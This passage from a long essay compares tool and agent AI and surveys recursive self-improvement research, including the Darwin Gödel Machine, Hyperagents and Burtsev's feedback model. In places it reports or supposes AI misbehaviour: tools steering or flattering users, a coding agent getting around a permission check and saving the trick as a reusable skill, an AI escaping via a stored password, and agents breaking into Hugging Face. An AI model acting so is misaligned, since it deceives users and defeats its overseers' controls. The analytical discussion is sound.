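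Displaying the program's output to people also causes problems. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could recommend moving a pawn, but its full reason would be a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence that will supposedly produce a cure for cancer, people may have no way to check the claim. The program could look for explanations that people can understand and act on, but it would then be choosing what to display by its effect on the reader. Yudkowsky repeats a commenter's example in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

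That example depends on how the program chooses its output. Let *U* stand for how well an outcome scores. The program could choose the plan *a* that maximises

E[*U* | the user carries out *a*],

where E means the average over what might happen. Or it could choose the message *m* that maximises

E[*U* | the program displays *m*].

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that optimizing advice doesn't require optimizing it to be accepted. A misleading message doesn't raise the program's score if the program compares plans on the assumption that the user will follow them, but a false message can score highest if the program compares messages by what happens after people read them. This distinction answers the example about the disease, provided that developers do score plans and not reactions. Drexler also warns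 that competition may favor systems whose messages are "perversely appealing".

Users' reactions are often the easiest thing for developers to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively, which it attributed partly to training that had given new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Kenton and colleagues found a subtler case in a proposal for safer recommendation systems, which rewards a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for real clicks. If the developers build that model from past users' behavior, the recommender's choices will still depend on how its recommendations change people's opinions. It would then be influencing those opinions in a goal-directed way, even though it only puts items on a screen.

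Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to deceive therefore holds only for some tools, depending on how developers score their output. Removing the instruction to execute doesn't guarantee that it holds.

### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the same Oxford institute, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might recommend being turned into an agent. If people ask it for the best plan to reach some goal with the money, energy and influence they have, the tool itself is also one of their resources, and its intelligence may make it the most useful one. For almost any goal, then, the best plan will be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the more intelligent the tool is, the better this plan becomes. The tool might not recommend this openly. Its plan might instead involve copying the software into an agent, or lead people to consult the tool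 constantly and always follow its advice.

One commenter replied that if you ask Google Maps the way to Tunbridge Wells, it doesn't send you to Timbuktu. Another expected that a tool told to do a limited task and then stop would do exactly that. Armstrong answered that even if a tool stops after suggesting a plan, the plan could still create an agent. He admitted that his example was a toy one and that the real question was how far it generalised.

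Whether a tool stays a tool depends largely on which plans it can consider. Google Maps can recommend only routes, so it will never recommend connecting itself to a car. A language model can produce any text, so if a user asks how to keep a website running all night, it might well suggest letting an AI agent watch the server. That would often be reasonable advice. The model needs no hidden motive to give it, and the user can still refuse.

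People can also turn a tool into an agent without the tool's advice. In 2011, Tallinn warned Karnofsky that someone could connect a powerful question-answering system to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. The master program would repeatedly query the system for the action that best served the goal and carry out each answer. In his example, the goal was to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and the actions were sending data over the internet. A participant in the discussion of Armstrong's post asked how anyone could stop people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time. Karnofsky's plan to drop approvals that had proved unnecessary would be one such step.

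### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern gives two reasons to expect those steps. One is economic and relies on Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a process can get when only part of it speeds up. If a human step takes a fraction *h* of the original time, speeding up everything else can never make the whole process more than 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed.

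Suppose an AI system takes 50 minutes to do a job and a person then spends 10 minutes checking it. Since the check takes a sixth of the total time, a faster AI system can make the process at most six times as fast. The table shows what happens as the system improves.

| AI system's time | Total with the check | Total without it | Gain in speed from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 60 minutes | 50 minutes | 1.2 times |
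| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 times |
| 30 seconds | 10.5 minutes | 30 seconds | 21 times |

The check takes ten minutes in every row, but the reward for dropping it grows enormously. A firm that would have rejected the idea in the first row might feel forced to drop the check by the last, especially if a competitor already had.

Gwern adds that people's checking may lose its value. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later, players contributed mainly by choosing among moves that several programs suggested, and by about 2007 human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, were deciding more and more games. Yudkowsky had made a related point about ordinary software, that a computer rearranges its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without first getting a person's approval.

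But Amdahl's law is about delay, and in many jobs delay matters less than the number of jobs finished. A company can hire more people to check in parallel, or check only a sample or the jobs that could go badly wrong. If one job in a hundred contains an error that would cost £1,000, checking is worth up to £10 a job, which could pay for ten minutes of a checker's time. Drexler argues that people can guide and monitor research from outside its fast loop, and that competition gives firms little reason to hand strategic decisions to machines. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the move to agents, though he expects the pressure to continue. The economic argument for agents is therefore strongest when decisions are frequent and fast, and mistakes do little harm.

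### Choosing what to compute and observe

Gwern also argues that agency makes a system better at finding things out. Suppose a spam filter gives each message a score between 0 and 1 and has to learn the cutoff above which people call a message spam. If it learns from randomly chosen messages that people have labelled, it needs roughly a thousand to locate the cutoff to within 0.001. If it can choose which messages to ask about, it needs only ten, because it can pick one in the middle of the remaining range each time and rule out half, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1/*ε* with random examples but only to log(1/*ε*) with chosen ones, where *ε* is the error allowed.

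Gwern finds similar gains across machine learning. Networks do better when they can focus on the relevant parts of an image or spend longer on hard cases. A robot arm is unlikely to learn to grip from random movements, because few of them end in a grip. It has to try its best guess and improve on that. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

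He also offers a short proof that agents can always do at least as well as tools. An agent can match the corresponding tool by taking no action except reporting, and it can do better where other actions help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to act. It also compares only performance, so it is not by itself an argument for letting AI systems act freely.

Gwern also uses the word "action" very broadly. A network that chooses where to look in an image doesn't affect the outside world, and Karnofsky could count this choice as part of a tool's calculation. Asking people for new labels does go beyond a fixed dataset D, but it is still very different from sending trading orders. Gwern's examples show that a system learns better when it can choose its computations and questions, but not that it needs powers such as control of a bank account.

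Language models have since provided mixed evidence. They got most of their breadth by predicting text people had already written, with little or no choice about what to observe. Reinforcement learning then made them much better at tasks such as coding. In his own essay, Gwern calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, and describes his surprise at how well GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could imitate agents after training only on prediction. His observation about GPT-3 counts against the hope that a system trained only to predict would have nothing agent-like in it.

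### The case for keeping AI a tool

Drexler's main proposal is to think of advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which does a task such as translation or engineering design. One of these services can be developing new services, and together they could eventually do everything a general AI agent could. Some services would be agents, but they would be products like the others, not what drives progress. AI research also consists of tasks, so the services could speed it up without any single system rewriting itself. Drexler argues that by the time anyone could build a powerful self-modifying agent, the services would already do what people might have wanted it for.

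This is a good answer to the claim that great capability requires an agent, but a weaker one to the claim that people will build agents anyway. Drexler accepts that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, and that researchers need to study how to prevent agent-like behavior from emerging when many services are combined. The Hugging Face break-in was a similar case, although the components were already agents.

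Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, defend tools on moral grounds. In their view, people should decide which ends are worth pursuing and what means are acceptable before using an "intelligent tool". They want AI to help people exercise their abilities in work and politics, not to replace those activities. They also oppose building machines with human or superhuman reason, because using such a machine as a tool would repeat Aristotle's mistake about slavery. Aristotle claimed that some people were naturally suited to be instruments, while admitting that nobody could tell them apart from anyone else.

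Ober and Tasioulas don't mean quite the same thing by "tool" as Karnofsky does. They could count a mine-clearing robot as an intelligent tool even if it chooses every movement itself, as long as people have decided that it should clear mines and how. Karnofsky would call that robot an agent. But Ober and Tasioulas also propose a qualified right to a human decision, which would forbid AI systems from making certain decisions or allow people to opt out or appeal. For those decisions, the law would require something close to Karnofsky's tool.

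In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) sides with Ober and Tasioulas against the historian Yuval Harari, who had claimed on television that AI is an agent and not a tool. She reserves the word "agent" for beings that act with forethought, intention and the ability to reflect on themselves, which she thinks machines currently lack. The systems that broke into Hugging Face might not have been agents by this standard, but they still broke in, so the definition needn't affect how much caution they call for.

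Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a more technical way to keep AI from becoming an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), written with colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One part produces theories that could explain the available data. The other uses those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that show its uncertainty. Training would reward the system for explaining the world, not for pleasing or imitating people. In Karnofsky's terms, it would stop before choosing any action.

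Bengio and his colleagues suggest using Scientist AI to help researchers and to guard other systems. For example, before an agent ran a command, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the command would cause serious harm, and the software would block it if the estimate exceeded a limit such as one in ten thousand. People could then use agents while relying on a predictor that has no stake in the outcome. The paper is a research plan and doesn't report a working Scientist AI, so it can't show how good the estimates would be or how much performance the design would lose. Tallinn's master program is also a problem for the proposal, because anyone able to query the predictor about one action could write a loop that queries it about thousands and carries out the most effective one. The safety of the whole system would therefore depend on controlling who can build that loop.

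### What companies sold in 2025 and 2026

Karnofsky expected general AI to appear first as a tool, and for a while he was right. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, answered questions in a chat window, and people decided what to do with the answers. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser to fill in forms and place orders. Anthropic followed in February with Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By 2026, developers were running very large numbers of agents, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

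He was also right that developers could separate calculation from execution, since a language model acts only through its scaffold. But this also makes the two easy to connect. A basic scaffold is a short program, much like the master program Tallinn described. Connecting a model to one is the equivalent of hooking up the car, and developers found it tempting as well as easy. Companies now also sell rides in real driverless cars.

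Language models fit other parts of Karnofsky's picture less well. He expected a tool to consider possible actions, score each one and show the scores, so that people could see how it reached its answer. A language model need not do this in any form people can inspect. It may write out its reasoning, which helped METR's investigators work out what the agents were doing in July, but that text is not a complete record of the calculation.

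Armstrong was right that turning the tool into an agent would often be the best available plan, though people didn't need a scheming machine to suggest it. They could see for themselves that an assistant which fixes a program is worth more than one which explains how to fix it. This supports Gwern's economic argument, and so does the history of approval steps. Claude Code asks by default before it runs most commands, but users can switch the questions off. If thirty thousand agents each ran thirty commands and a person took ten seconds over each one, approving them all would take 2,500 hours. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

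Programmers still choose many of the tasks and review finished work, even if they no longer approve each command. Drexler's description of agents as one kind of product among others fits the market well, since companies sell the same models for translation, search and conversation. He put less emphasis on how many of these services a single general model would be able to provide. Because the same model can do both jobs, a new scaffold is enough to turn a translation service into an agent.

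### Agency without self-improvement, and the reverse

None of this required the models to improve themselves. Whether a system is an agent and whether it improves itself are separate questions, and real systems exist for every combination of answers.

| | Does not improve itself | Improves itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Not an agent** | Rybka, a chess program, when it suggests a move to its user | SpamAssassin, an email filter, with automatic learning switched on |
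| **Agent** | A Waymo driverless car between software updates | AlphaGo while it trains by playing against itself |

Rybka is one of Karnofsky's examples of a tool. The Waymo car is an agent because it chooses how to steer and brake, and keeps adjusting to what happens on the road. It runs software that the company has tested and that stays the same until the next update.

SpamAssassin judges messages partly by statistics about the words in them. When its other rules find that a message is very clearly spam or very clearly genuine, it can add that message's words to the statistics. If those rules are mostly right, it gets better at recognising spam without anyone's help. But it doesn't try out different labels to see what effects they have, and it would go on labelling in the same way if people began to want their junk mail. It improves itself in a small way but is not an agent by either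 definition.

AlphaGo in training is an agent, though only on a Go board. It selects moves, plays them, and changes its policy based on which moves lead to wins. Its improvement was far more impressive than the spam filter's.

Karnofsky thought that even a general tool could go through limited self-improvement and become a better tool. Drexler goes further and argues that AI research could improve AI indefinitely without a self-transforming agent. Researchers have already built small parts of such a process. Gwern lists dozens of papers in which one neural network, or another search program, designs other networks. The program proposes a design, ordinary software trains and tests it, and the result guides the next proposal. Such a system can produce better networks without internet access or a goal in the outside world. A rule that applied only to agents might therefore not cover it, just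 as a rule that applied only to self-improvement would cover the spam filter but not the driverless car.

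## Kinds of self-improvement, from tuning to recursion

SpamAssassin and AlphaGo both count as self-improving. A program that rewrote its own learning method would also count, and it would be much closer to the machine I. J. Good described. These cases differ in which part of the system changes and whether that part goes on to produce later changes.

### Six steps

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) arranges the possible changes in six steps. The paper is a design proposal with no experiments, but its ordering is useful. A coding assistant can serve as an example. It is a fixed-weight model in a scaffold, and its user asks it to repair a program that mishandles dates.

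On the lowest step, the assistant revises its answer. Its first repair fails a test, so it writes a second one that passes. This isn't yet self-improvement, because only the repair has changed and the assistant may make the same mistake the next day.

The assistant can also store a memory, such as a note that dates in this project put the day before the month. The note lasts until someone deletes it, and it helps whenever the scaffold includes it in the model's context.

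The third step is to acquire a skill. The assistant writes a short script that checks every date in a project and saves it for later use. An assistant can also save bad habits this way. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that both get around a permission check. One does it once and keeps no record. The other saves the trick as a skill, gets a high score for the task and uses the trick again. A model trained on that agent's work may then learn the trick too.

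On the fourth step, the assistant changes its prompts and routines. It might add a standing instruction to run all the tests before editing anything. That instruction affects every later task, including those that have nothing to do with dates, until someone revises it.

The fifth step changes the weights, for example by training the model on its own successful repairs. The model then keeps what it learned even if somebody removes the scaffold and all its notes. The surest way to undo the change is to restore an earlier copy of the model.

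In the last step, the assistant changes the procedure that produces its other changes. Suppose a routine reads the day's failures every night and proposes a new instruction for each failure. If the assistant rewrites this routine to look for causes that several failures share, the revised routine will produce all later instructions. A system can take this step without taking the earlier ones. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, which improves its exploration policies while the underlying coding agent stays the same.

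Yang rates the risk as low for revising an answer and highest for changing the improvement procedure. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a small change can matter more than its step suggests. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) gives the example of an AI that gains only a new memory, the password that lets it out of its computer.

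### Other ways to divide them

Gong and colleagues use three broader categories. Local improvement lasts only for the current task, as when the assistant revises an answer. Persistent adaptation carries changes to memories, skills, routines or weights into later tasks. Recursive development changes the procedures that generate, evaluate or accept future updates.

They also distinguish how long a change lasts, how much of itself the system can modify, and how much of the process runs without outside help, all of which can vary independently. AlphaGo's self-play needed nobody to supply or judge games, but it could change only its skill at Go. A company's engineers might let a model propose changes to almost anything in its scaffold and still approve each one by hand.

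Turchin and Denkenberger's older scheme sorts changes by whether they affect the system's hardware, learning, code or goals, so it includes some changes that Yang's steps leave out, such as getting more processors. The 2026 schemes count learning as self-improvement, but Turchin and Denkenberger say people usually don't, because most narrow AI systems learn.

The word "recursive" also has a looser meaning in the 2018 scheme, where it applies to any series of self-improvements in which later ones use the results of earlier ones. A trading program that spent its profits on more processors, and the extra profits on still more, would qualify even if it never changed how it worked. Turchin and Denkenberger treat an increase in the ability to improve oneself as a special case, which they call "meta-improving".

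They think a system could become very powerful without recursion. They count about 30 kinds of improvement and suppose each only doubles the system's ability. If the gains multiply, ability grows by a factor of 2³⁰, or more than a billion. But gains often overlap. For example, a program that stores its past results has less arithmetic left to do, so faster arithmetic helps it less. The calculation shows how modest gains could compound, but it isn't evidence that they would.

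### The test for recursion

The test is whether a change alters the process that makes the next change. Yang puts this in symbols. Let *A* be the system, *D* its recorded experience, *B* its budget and *I* the procedure that improves it, so that the next version is

*A*′ = *I*(*A*, *D*, *B*).

The process is recursive if the changes it accepts alter *I* or the range of changes that *I* can effectively find. Repeatedly following the same instruction to reflect on past mistakes doesn't qualify. A recursive process can also make *I* worse, so to show recursive self-improvement, an experimenter has to show that the altered procedure produces better changes than the original would have.

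A learning thermostat fails the test. It changes its heating schedule as it learns when people are at home, but the rule it uses to turn their habits into a schedule stays the same.

AlphaZero is a harder case. Its neural network estimates from a position who will win and which moves are worth considering. A search program uses these estimates to explore several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would pick alone. AlphaZero plays games against itself using this search, and training adjusts the network's weights to bring its estimates closer to the search's choices and the final results. A better network makes the search better, which produces better games to learn from.

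Each gain therefore helps produce the next, which seems to meet Turchin and Denkenberger's loose definition, although they describe AlphaZero's success as "without recursion". AlphaZero fails the stricter test because, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents*, people designed the learning algorithm used in self-play and it stays fixed. Getting better at chess does not help AlphaZero design a learning algorithm. The rules of the game define success, so further training adds little once the program plays about as well as its design allows.

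A coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold passes if it changes something it uses for rewriting. For example, it passes if it gives itself a tool for editing single lines instead of whole files, because it can use that tool for its next modification. If it only changes the format of its progress reports, it fails. Gong and colleagues make the same point about A Self-Improving Coding Agent, a system that revised its own code and scored better on benchmarks. The higher scores alone don't show whether it also got better at revising.

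For a model that helps train its successor, the answer depends on the kind of help. If it writes practice problems for a training program that stays the same, the same procedure produces different weights. If it redesigns the training program, and the successor then takes over that job, the procedure itself has changed. The improving system is then the series of models together with the company that builds them, since no single model has altered itself. Turchin and Denkenberger suggested treating an AI and the people working on it as one self-improving unit. Google was their main example, and they expected the speed of human thought to limit how fast such a unit could improve.

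Kavukcuoglu told the *Financial Times* that Google DeepMind's recent advances and faster releases were partly due to recursive self-improvement, according to *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability* (Faridi, 2026). Faridi defines the term as techniques that let AI systems help improve their later versions. That definition covers both writing practice problems and redesigning the training program, so the comments don't establish that the lab's models pass the stricter test.

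### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The machine starts with a utility function *u*, which scores how well things go, and a set of axioms describing its hardware, its software and its surroundings. While one part of the software deals with the outside world, another searches for proofs. It looks for a rewrite that satisfies

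*u*(make this rewrite now) > *u*(keep searching).

Suppose the machine has 1,000 seconds left and solves one problem per second. A rewrite that takes 100 seconds and doubles its speed would let it solve 1,800 problems instead of 1,000. But suppose that with another 200 seconds of searching it would find a rewrite that takes 100 seconds and triples its speed, and that making the first rewrite would rule out the second. If it waited, it would solve 200 problems during the search and 700 × 3 = 2,100 after the second rewrite, for a total of 2,300. The inequality is therefore false for the first rewrite, and the machine keeps searching.

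Because the right-hand side includes every rewrite the machine might find later, any change it makes is the best available according to *u*. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls such changes globally optimal. The machine can also replace its own proof searcher, so it meets the test for recursion more fully than any system people have built, but the rule that governs its hardware stays fixed. The builder supplies the measure of success and the axioms. If the axioms describe the world wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful change is beneficial.

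The demand for proof also makes the design impractical. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) quotes Schmidhuber's admission that even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove effective. For real software, that would be nearly all of them. A new testing tool may improve a coding agent's work in one setting and worsen it in another, and nobody knows how to prove whether it will help.

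### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with experiment. The system starts with one simple coding agent, which runs on a fixed-weight model and has tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from its archive of agents. The parent studies records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The resulting agent joins the archive if it still works and can still edit code.

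Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance. This matters because a change that lowers the score may lead to a higher score later. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which consists of real bugs in Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks used for selection, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full set. Some of this difference is probably luck, since the top scorer among many agents on 50 tasks is likely to be one that those tasks happened to suit. The agents invented practical techniques, such as viewing part of a file or making several attempts and choosing the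 best.

The researchers tested whether the agents had become better at improving themselves by running another version in which the original agent made every modification. That version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. The full system improved more, which is evidence of recursion. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it would have kept improving after round 80. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the best agent it produced still fell short of the leading commercial systems.

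The evolved scaffold also worked with other models. With the original scaffold, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, about the same as the older model. It outperformed the older model only with the evolved scaffold's better tools, which raised its score to 59.5 percent.

The model's weights and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed fixed. People wrote the tests used to measure success. Relying on these tests assumes that an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at modifying itself. This is plausible because self-modification is itself a coding task, but an agent selected for its poetry might not get better at rewriting its code.

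### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system with a similar cycle of variation and selection, which people mostly use to improve other programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, software that scores each new version. Language models then propose edits to the code. The evaluator runs the edited programs, and the best correct ones go into a database from which the next edits start.

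Google reported that AlphaEvolve improved the program that manages its servers, which saved 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity, according to Garattoni's Brazilian magazine article *Nova IA do Google é capaz de criar e aperfeiçoar algoritmos*. Google also reported that AlphaEvolve made training new versions of Gemini, its main language model, 1 percent faster.

The saving in training is more interesting because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it helped speed up training of the model that will propose its future edits. But a model that trains faster isn't necessarily better at proposing edits, and 1 percent is small. If every later round saved another 1 percent, it would take 69 rounds to halve the training time.

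During a run, the task, the evaluator and Gemini's weights stay fixed. AlphaEvolve can work on its own code, but Garattoni notes that it does so only when told to. People also supply the measure of success, which can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that their evaluators had to include before AlphaEvolve would give valid answers.

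### The successors of 2026

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reports the highest benchmark score among the Darwin Gödel Machine's successors. Its system raised a fairly small model's score on Polyglot from 50.8 to 93.3 percent by changing only the scaffold. The system can show an agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task, instead of one failure at a time. If two failures each have five possible causes but share only two of them, an agent that assumes a common cause has two causes to check instead of five.

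This is a large gain, and the agents did improve their coding, but Liu and colleagues made the main change to the improvement procedure by inventing the new ways of making modifications.

*Hyperagents* provides stronger evidence of recursion. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote a fixed step that turned test results into instructions about what to improve. In the new system, a program called a hyperagent contains both the part that does tasks and the part that makes modifications, and can rewrite either.

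The researchers let hyperagents practise on predicting whether conferences would accept papers and on designing rewards for a simulated robot. They then gave the hyperagents a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and 50 rounds to produce a better grader. The part that makes modifications stayed fixed during these rounds, so the result measured how good it had already become at making them.

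| Part carried over from practice | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 points |
| The part that does tasks | 10 points |
| The part that makes modifications | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

Nearly all the benefit came from the part that makes changes. During practice, it had added a record of which changes helped and a memory for its plans and conclusions, neither of which is specific to papers or robots. This comes close to showing directly that a program improved its ability to improve.

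The gain is less dramatic than the table suggests, because the untrained grader scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format. In a longer comparison, hyperagents could modify every part of themselves for 200 rounds. Those with practice reached 64 percent and those without it reached 61 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Practice gave them a head start, but it is unclear whether it let them reach a higher score. The models' weights, the tasks and the scoring were fixed, and the selection of parents was also fixed in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues accept that they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

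### Karnofsky's observation

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints a 2012 critique in which Karnofsky wrote that the idea of a self-improving algorithm sounds very powerful but did not seem to have led to many "explosions" in software. He added that the idea could also apply to narrow AI, so if it were as powerful as it sounds, one might expect narrow programs to have shown that power already.

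This still holds as a description of published experiments. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September survey, Wen (2026) concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but that existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. AlphaZero's rapid improvement might deserve to be called an explosion, but only within board games.

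The observation was weaker evidence in 2012 than it may have seemed. Apart from a few research programs such as Eurisko, which revised its own rules of thumb, software of that time could rarely alter the process that improved it. A compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, can translate its own source code and so produce a faster compiler. But the faster compiler produces the same output as before, so repeating the process gains nothing. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that such optimisation gains around 20 percent before levelling off. The lack of runaway improvement in programs like this is therefore little evidence about programs that can change how they improve.

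Researchers have now built some systems that can improve themselves, and those haven't set off an intelligence explosion either. This is better evidence for Karnofsky's view, though it comes from runs of a few hundred rounds at most, with frozen weights. Testing also slows such systems down. Turchin and Denkenberger report that confirming a 1 percent improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games, and by ordinary statistics an improvement half that size needs about four times as many. Once a system has found the large improvements, it needs more and more testing to confirm the small ones.

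Karnofsky also expected the relevant abilities to arrive with or after strong general AI, but the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved a limited form of recursion using a 2024 model that fell far short of strong general AI. He thought a tool's self-improvement could stop after a set number of rounds, and the published experiments work much like this, with budgets of 80, 100 or 200 rounds. AI companies have no fixed number of rounds when they use each model to help build the next. Whether the gains grow or fade over many generations depends on the conditions that allow improvement to sustain itself.

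## When self-improvement begins to sustain itself

Self-improvement sustains itself only if each gain leads to another at least as large. A system that gets better at improving itself may still gain less from each round than from the one before. I. J. Good left this possibility open when he predicted an intelligence explosion, and the published experiments are too short to show whether it happens.

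### Gains that fade and gains that grow

Suppose a team improves its AI system by one unit. The better system helps the team find *R* more units in the next round, those lead to *R*² units in the round after, and so on. The total is 1 + *R* + *R*² + …, which approaches 1/(1 − *R*) if *R* is below 1 and grows without limit otherwise.

| *R* | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Total in the long run |
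|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 15.9 | No limit |

The process is recursive in every row, because each gain helps produce the next. With *R* at 0.5, though, the loop produces nearly all of its total gain by the fifth round. The rows for 0.9 and 1.1 differ greatly in the long run but start out much alike. The second round brings 0.9 units in one and 1.1 in the other, a difference that a noisy benchmark could easily miss.

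Real teams also keep making improvements of their own. Suppose people add one unit of improvement every round, on top of whatever the earlier gains bring. With *R* at 0.5, the gain per round goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and levels off at 2, so the pace of progress permanently doubles but the loop won't double it again. With *R* at 1.1, the gain per round goes from 1 to 2.1 to 3.3 and keeps rising. A team whose pace has doubled can't yet tell which of these is happening.

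*R* may also fall, since researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. If it starts at 1.3 and drops by 0.1 every round, the gain per round rises from 1 to about 1.7 by the fourth round, holds for one more round, and then shrinks. The total gain levels off just below 12, though someone who saw only the first four rounds would have good reason to expect an explosion. An online essay, *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, argues that every feedback loop eventually meets a limit, and that the first half of the resulting S-shaped curve looks exactly like exponential growth.

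### What the ratio depends on

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out what *R* would depend on in AI research. He calls *R* a reproduction number, the term epidemiologists use for infections. Nuclear engineers use a similar number for chain reactions.

His model follows the research capability of AI, *x*. This is the average, over a fixed set of tasks, of the logarithm of how many times cheaper each task has become. If every task costs half what it did, *x* has risen by ln 2, or about 0.69. Three quantities then determine *R*:

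- **Recursive gain**, *a*, is the proportional rise in research productivity that each small rise in *x* would bring if nothing got in the way.
- **Operational closure**, *χ*, is the fraction of that gain, between 0 and 1, that survives review, testing and training and reaches a successor system.
- **Frontier hardening**, *σ*, is the proportional fall in research productivity for each small rise in *x*, because the remaining improvements are harder to find.

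The reproduction number is *R* = *χa*/*σ*. Suppose *a* is 3, *χ* is 0.5 and *σ* is 2. If *x* rises by 0.01, help from better AI makes research 1.5 percent more productive, but the harder problems make it 2 percent less productive. *R* is 0.75, so the gain fades.

The boundary follows from Burtsev's equation for the speed of progress,

d*x*/d*t* = *r* · *f*(*x*) · e^Φ.

Here *r* is the research effort that does not depend on AI, *f*(*x*) shrinks at the rate *σ* as problems get harder, and Φ is the help from AI, which grows by *χa* for each unit of *x*. This help arrives after a delay *τ*, because a successor system takes time to build. Now suppose capability is slightly ahead of its expected path, by a lead *ξ*, and let *v* be the speed along that path. The present lead makes further improvements harder to find, while the lead from a time *τ* ago makes research more productive:

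d*ξ*/d*t* = −*vσ* · *ξ*(*t*) + *vχa* · *ξ*(*t* − *τ*).

At the boundary, the lead neither grows nor shrinks. It has the same value at both times and the left side is zero, so *χa* = *σ* and *R* = 1. To see what happens above the boundary, try a lead that grows as e^(*λt*). The equation becomes

*λ* + *vσ* = *vχa* · e^(−*λτ*).

As *λ* increases from zero, the left side rises and the right side falls. If *χa* is greater than *σ*, the right side starts out larger, so the two sides meet at a positive *λ* and the lead grows.

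The condition for the boundary doesn't depend on the speed *v* or the delay *τ*. In this model, a company that doubles its research effort can make faster progress without getting any closer to self-sustaining improvement. But the delay does limit a lead's growth rate to ln *R*/*τ*. If *R* is 1.1 and a new system takes half a year, a lead needs at least 3.6 years to double, so crossing the boundary could be rather undramatic.

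The derivation makes some strong assumptions. It treats capability as a single number and requires *χ*, *a* and *σ* to change slowly compared with the lead. It describes small departures from a path, so an *R* above 1 doesn't imply endless growth. It also assumes that adding researchers and computers doesn't change *χ*, *a* or *σ*. That is doubtful, since more computers could shorten the wait for experiments, and Burtsev accepts that computing power can raise *χ* or *a*.

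He illustrates the model with scenarios that differ only in *a*. In them, he assumes two levels of capability: artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a range of valuable tasks, and a much higher level he calls artificial superintelligence (ASI). The highest values of *R* in the table follow from his formulas.

| Highest *R* reached | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
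|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 72 |
| 0.18 | 21 | 53 |
| 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev took the 24 years from surveys of experts and chose most of the other numbers to show different kinds of behavior, so the rows are useful for comparison, not as forecasts. Feedback that never comes near the boundary shortens the second interval by 19 years. In the row where *R* peaks at 1.06, it falls back below 1 before AGI arrives, so there may be no moment when anyone notices a takeoff.

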